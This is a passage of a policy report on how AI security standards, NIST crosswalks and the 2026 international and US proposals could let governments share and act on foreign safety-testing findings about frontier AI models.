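Work on standards for the AI Act has been slower. The first, on quality management, took more than three years from the Commission's request to adoption. It was meant to carry legal weight, so its drafters had much more to argue about.

### Limited help under the EU AI Act

A company that follows EN 304 223 is not presumed to conform with the AI Act, because the Commission did not request the standard. It went through ETSI's procedure for standards that its members propose. The Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no related EU directive or regulation.

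The choice of procedure also affected who could vote. According to ETSI's *NSOs Guide* (2023), only national bodies from the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) vote on standards that the Commission requests. Britain could vote on a standard based on its code, but it would have had no vote if the Commission had requested the same text.

ETSI says the standard can support the Act's cybersecurity provisions, particularly for high-risk systems. It can in the sense that the Dutch company could show a regulator its records, but the company would still have to prove that its measures satisfied Article 15(5), the Act's cybersecurity requirement for high-risk systems.

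CEN and CENELEC are preparing a different standard for that article, prEN 18282. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), covers five kinds of threat: poisoned data, poisoned models, inputs designed to make a model err, theft of confidential information and flaws in the model. It deals with preventing, detecting and responding to each threat, repairing the damage and limiting the consequences.

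The Dutch company could probably reuse its records of where its data came from. However, the draft has separate sections on testing a system's resistance to poisoning and on acceptance criteria, while EN 304 223 requires security testing only in general terms. A company that had followed EN 304 223 would therefore probably need to run more tests before it could rely on the new standard.

The draft went out for comment in May 2026, more than eight months behind schedule. CEN-CENELEC planned to publish the standard in January 2027, so the Commission could still cite it before the rules for hiring systems start in December 2027. Britain must adopt this standard too, so British companies will eventually have two European standards on AI security, only one of them designed for the Act.

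### Who has adopted EN 304 223

ETSI's rules required national standards organisations to publish EN 304 223 as a national standard by 30 September 2026 and withdraw any conflicting ones. Estonia had done so by the end of 2025, and Slovenia followed in 2026. These organisations also normally agree not to start national work that could undermine a European standard while ETSI is preparing it. This arrangement prevents fragmentation among standards bodies quite effectively, but it does not bind legislators.

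National standards bodies must adopt the standard, but companies can ignore it, so national adoption is a poor measure of how widely it is used. ETSI expects the standard to lower compliance costs for businesses but gives no figures. It also encourages countries outside Europe to adopt the standard, but its article names none that have.

### Crosswalks with Singapore and Japan

NIST has used a less demanding method, crosswalks, to match its voluntary guidance with Singapore's and Japan's. The first crosswalk with Singapore, NIST (2023), was meant to reduce the cost of meeting several sets of requirements, according to ZDNET's *Singapore and US sync up on AI governance*.

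A second crosswalk with Singapore, NIST (2025), covers generative AI and consists almost entirely of clause numbers. It matches 19 American recommendations to a single Singaporean item, 9.10.1. Under Singapore's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, companies mark each item "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and point to evidence. A company that has marked this item "yes" cannot assume it has followed all 19 recommendations, and the crosswalk does not show which ones it may have missed.

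The Japanese table is more informative. NIST's *Crosswalk 2* compares the American framework with Japan's AI Guidelines for Business on 39 topics and describes differences on six. For the other 33 it reports "No differences noted", which, according to a footnote, means there are no major conceptual differences.

One of the six is the row on adversarial attacks, which are attempts to manipulate an AI system:

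| American references | Japanese references | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 4.1, Manage 4.1, Measure 2.7 | Appendix 4.A.P-5.ii, Appendix 5.A.U-5.i | Both treat these attacks as a risk; NIST also stresses red teaming |

Suppose a Tokyo company that follows the Japanese guidelines wants to sell a customer-service chatbot to a Chicago bank that uses NIST's framework. Using the row, the company's staff can find the relevant passages without searching two long documents. They can probably reuse their analysis of possible attacks, and they learn that the bank may also expect red teaming, which means having people deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses.

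The company still has to pay for the red team. The row does not specify how long the testing should last, which attacks the testers should use or how many successful attacks would be too many. It also does not require the bank to accept work done in Japan. Finding the right passages may save a small company a few days of a lawyer's time, but the testing is likely to cost far more.

An American company that sells in Japan but only develops models would have to work out for itself what applies to it. Both Japanese passages come from appendices for businesses that provide or use AI systems, and the guidelines have a separate appendix for developers.

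Crosswalks also need updating whenever either framework changes. The 2023 table refers to a twelfth heading in Singapore's framework, "organisational considerations", which is not among the 11 principles in the current version. Countries that adopt a shared standard avoid this problem because they all revise the same text.

Crosswalks are nonetheless much easier to arrange, since nobody has to vote or give up a national framework. ETSI uses them too, and has matched EN 304 223 to a NIST profile on AI and cybersecurity and to Singapore's guidelines on securing AI, so that companies in countries that have not adopted the European standard can see how it relates to the guidance they already follow.

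## Proposals from 2026 for linking national testing

Crosswalks and shared standards can save companies work, but they don't oblige a government to act on another country's test of a model. In the second half of 2026, political leaders, the UN Secretary-General, members of the US Congress and several researchers proposed ways to connect national tests more closely. Most want test results to be comparable across countries. They disagree about who should be in charge and give few details about what a regulator must do when a foreign institute reports an alarming result.

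### The Finnish-Norwegian call

The leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September, three days before news broke of the White House's request about British testing. The appeal carries the names of 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and Kenya joined, but the United States, China, Britain and Japan had not done so at the launch.

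The leaders want companies to adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing", with independent evaluators given enough access to assess the risks. They want governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to trusted evaluation. They also ask UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

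The leaders address their demand for mandatory testing to companies, but only a law would make testing compulsory, because a company can drop a promise to test every model. The EU already has such a law for the riskiest general-purpose models. Signatories outside the EU would probably have to pass their own.

The request about trusted evaluation comes closest to addressing foreign tests, because a country with no testing institute could rely on work done elsewhere. But the text does not commit any government to accepting another government's test results.

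The obvious weakness is that neither the United States nor China, where most frontier developers are based, signed at the launch. Supporters can reply that countries can still sign and that more have done so. *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026) reports more than 30 signatory countries by mid-October. Britain and Japan have since signed the Paris Call, which cites the September appeal as groundwork.

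### The Paris Call

President Macron hosted the next round on 9 November. Six countries and ten companies signed the declaration at first, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but no longer listed the company Sakana AI. By 23 November, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

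Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed the declaration. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported the day after the meeting that Google, Meta, China and the United States had not, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. The declaration therefore covers the two companies at the centre of the year's disputes over British testing, but not the government that caused those disputes.

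Signatories agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing tools and stress-test results. They expect the safety institutes' network to help make results comparable. These measures would be useful for routine tests. But if AISI found that a model could break into hospital networks, the important details would be sensitive, so signatories would not have to publish them.

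Such a finding would have to be shared as an alert instead. The signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information on serious incidents and "other material precursor signals of serious harm", which could easily include a newly discovered ability. They also see value in exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They name no office to receive the alerts and set no deadline for sending them.

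In the Paris Call, developers promise to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". An American developer could argue that the US government's early review is one of those arrangements, so the Paris Call would probably not have prevented the September dispute even if both companies had already signed it.

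Signatories commit to safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". This wording could help because a government could recognise a British or Japanese testing standard instead of writing its own. Recognising a standard doesn't mean accepting every result that a foreign laboratory obtains with it, however.

The French safety group CeSIA objected that the declaration has no means of enforcement, and Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared limits on risk. Macron responded in a video message two weeks later that agreeing to the principles should be a condition of market access. That would make the declaration enforceable as a national or European rule. Legislators would then have to decide what "where appropriate" means, and Google and Meta would have to agree or risk losing customers.

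### The UN Secretary-General's appeal

At an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, António Guterres asked UN members to begin discussions on a framework for managing AI risks. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), it would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support for countries that cannot do all this alone. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted the framework ready within a year and also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses. His term ends in December, so his successor will have to hold governments to the deadline.

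The appeal is a call for negotiations, so it does not yet settle anything about foreign tests. According to a Chinese-language report by 谭 (2026), *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*, Guterres said that no single model for handling AI risks suits every country, and that countries should work together through comparable evaluations, common terms and lessons from serious accidents. This is closer to the safety institutes' approach than to a world regulator. The next day he told the Security Council that countries should also agree on common baselines for frontier systems, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

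Guterres also wants more countries to produce tests as well as receive them. A UN-backed scientific panel had just pointed out that models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. Kenyan testers might find, for example, that a model's safeguards fail in Kiswahili, a problem its American developer might not know about. The UN can involve countries that other groups leave out. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July had never taken part in any discussion on AI.

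Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off its access to a developer's models in an emergency, and said this had to be a condition of the sale. With such a contract, a small state like Barbados could act on a British warning the same day without persuading anyone in Washington. The switch would work for a model that the developer hosts, but not for downloaded weights that a criminal already has.

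The main obstacle is American opposition. The United States told the Security Council in 2025 that it rejected centralised international control of AI. The accord that President Trump signed with AI executives in September 2026 focuses mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Guterres argues that only the UN represents the whole world and therefore has the legitimacy to lead. That argument gives countries without AI developers a good reason to prefer the UN, but it gives the United States little reason to submit its companies to UN oversight. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). The G20 is a smaller forum that includes both the United States and China.

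### The bills in Congress

An international agreement can make the US government block an American model only if American law allows the government to do so. By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three main proposals for granting this power: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

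Officials would use a foreign warning about an AI model differently under each of the three proposed acts. Under the MONITOR Act, developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so a British finding would matter most if it arrived before the decision. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could check a warning against the model. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so officials would probably judge foreign findings case by case.

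Any of the three proposals would be better suited to stopping a domestic release than the export law the government used in June. But a power to block models does not by itself give foreign testers access, protect the secrets they send, or require the regulator to answer them. None of the proposals is law, so Congress can still decide these points.

Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that private companies can already dictate public decisions because no institution checks their claims. In June, Amazon's chief executive took the company's report on Fable 5 to Bessent, and within about a day the government had in effect shut the models down. Critics of a strong regulator fear that officials would use it against companies they dislike, or that companies would come to control it, but Rasser thinks the June shutdown showed the danger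 of not having one.

### Rasser's agency and the industry alternative

Rasser proposes a review agency created by statute, with emergency powers designed for AI, adequate resources and protection against capture. Every developer whose models raise comparable security questions would go through the same process. He also wants "a path toward allied mutual recognition".

His design is unusual because that last element would eventually give British or Japanese tests some standing in the United States. Recognition would be for allies, so it would not help China. Before any recognition, the agency would need methods that it could explain to a foreign government, and the two sides would have to agree on the technical conditions that made mutual recognition possible for firewalls and smart cards.

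On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested a body closer to industry. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes it as an American-led standards body modelled on FINRA, the organisation that US brokerage firms fund to regulate themselves under government supervision. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of release in the United States. On 17 July, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan.

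The council's article, whose three authors include former AI officials from the NSA and NIST, predicts that officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo will hesitate to let such a body set international standards. The article compares the body to credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and lost public trust during the 2008 financial crisis. Manufacturers also pay Common Criteria laboratories, but a government body reviews the laboratories' work.

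Secrecy would also be a problem. According to the paper, the body's findings would soon become national security assets, and its early access to every leading developer's models would make it a prime target for spies. American officials might then have good reasons to withhold a result from an ally, even if both countries had agreed to recognise each other's tests.

One 2026 proposal would separate specifications, testing tools and evaluation. Neutral funding, with none from AI companies, would pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", and industry would pay for shared testing tools. This could make it easier for countries to recognize each other's testing, because Japan could adopt the specifications and tools without having to trust the American evaluators.

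### A network or a single institution

Komaitis would build on the AI institutes that countries already have. His model is the internet, which grew without one organisation in charge. After the Morris worm disrupted large parts of it in 1988, governments, companies and universities set up separate teams to respond to incidents. In 1990 some of these teams founded FIRST, a forum for exchanging information across borders. Komaitis wants AI institutes to develop in the same way, so that testers in Nairobi could compare their results with those from London and repeat a test designed in Singapore.

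Komaitis lists what this would take: common standards for evaluation and reporting, trusted ways to share sensitive information, accreditation to show that an institute can handle frontier systems securely, and controlled access to models. The safety institutes' network has started on the standards, but access is harder. An incident team in 1990 could examine the computers on its own network, whereas AISI depends on developers for access to unreleased models, and the White House can interfere with that access. Komaitis acknowledges that AI is far more concentrated than the internet. This concentration makes independent expertise more valuable, as he argues, but it also makes it easier for one government to cut off the experts' access.

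That weakness is the main argument for a single institution. The September call describes a body that could "enable verification" and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. If China and the United States doubted each other's tests, a body that both had accepted might be able to check those tests. It would also give a country like Barbados one place to report a warning, instead of approaching each developer and government separately.

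Komaitis thinks the call's demands for testing and common standards are essential, but that the new institution "deserves more thought". He worries about making AI governance depend on one centre of authority and expertise. If that centre's test missed a dangerous ability, governments without their own testers would miss it too. Supporters can answer that the call is for UN members to build on existing mechanisms and for every region to have evaluation capacity, so the new body could coordinate national institutes without replacing them. The two sides are then fairly close on who should run the tests, but differ more on whether anyone above national governments should be able to demand a response.

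### If a British or Japanese institute found a danger

Suppose AISI or Japan's institute tests an American model already on sale and finds that it can break into a hospital's network without human help, which American testers had missed. Under the arrangements in place in December 2026, the institute could warn the developer and CAISI, but neither would have to accept the finding. The US government could restrict the model through export law, as it did in June, but that might cut off the country that sent the warning. The proposals would change these arrangements to varying degrees.

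| Proposal | Who must be told? | Who may act? | Must the US regulator accept the finding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish-Norwegian call | Nobody, though governments should share reports of serious incidents | The developer and national governments | No |
| Paris Call | Nobody, though signatories favour sharing early warnings | The developer, under the oversight of national authorities | No |
| UN appeal | UN members would have to negotiate this | UN members would have to negotiate this | Only if the United States agreed to it |
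| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | Depends on the law Congress passes | A new US regulator, which could block the model | Depends on the law Congress passes |
| Rasser's agency | Depends on the agreement with each ally | The US government, with new emergency powers | Possibly, once the two countries recognise each other's tests |
| Komaitis's network | Other institutes, through trusted channels | Each government, under its own law | No, but comparable methods would help it check |
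| Single international body | The body, if its members agreed to that | The states that the body convenes | Only if the United States agreed to it |

The United States would find it easier to accept a duty to respond to the finding than a duty to adopt it outright. A duty to adopt it would be hard to defend, because the foreign institute might have made a mistake or tested the model without filters that its real users cannot remove. Under a duty to respond, AISI could send its logs, and the US regulator could have ten days to repeat the attack and either act or explain in writing why it would not. The logs would show the model carrying out the attack, so American testers would know exactly what to try. Neither the September call nor the Paris Call contains a duty to respond.

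The institute would also need a safe way to send the evidence. Britain could use the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, but Japan is not a member, so its institute would need another secure route. American testers might therefore receive a finding in full from Britain but only a summary of the same finding from Japan.

Legal liability could put pressure on the developer even if the US regulator did nothing. The Paris Call's signatories want laws to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders, and Mottley said a developer should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank. A developer that had ignored a detailed warning from AISI would probably find it harder to argue in court that nobody could have foreseen the attack.

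Other governments could also act without waiting for the US government. A warning from the UK or Japan could prompt the European Commission to use its AI Act powers to test the model and restrict it in the EU. The developer might then fix the model for its American customers too.
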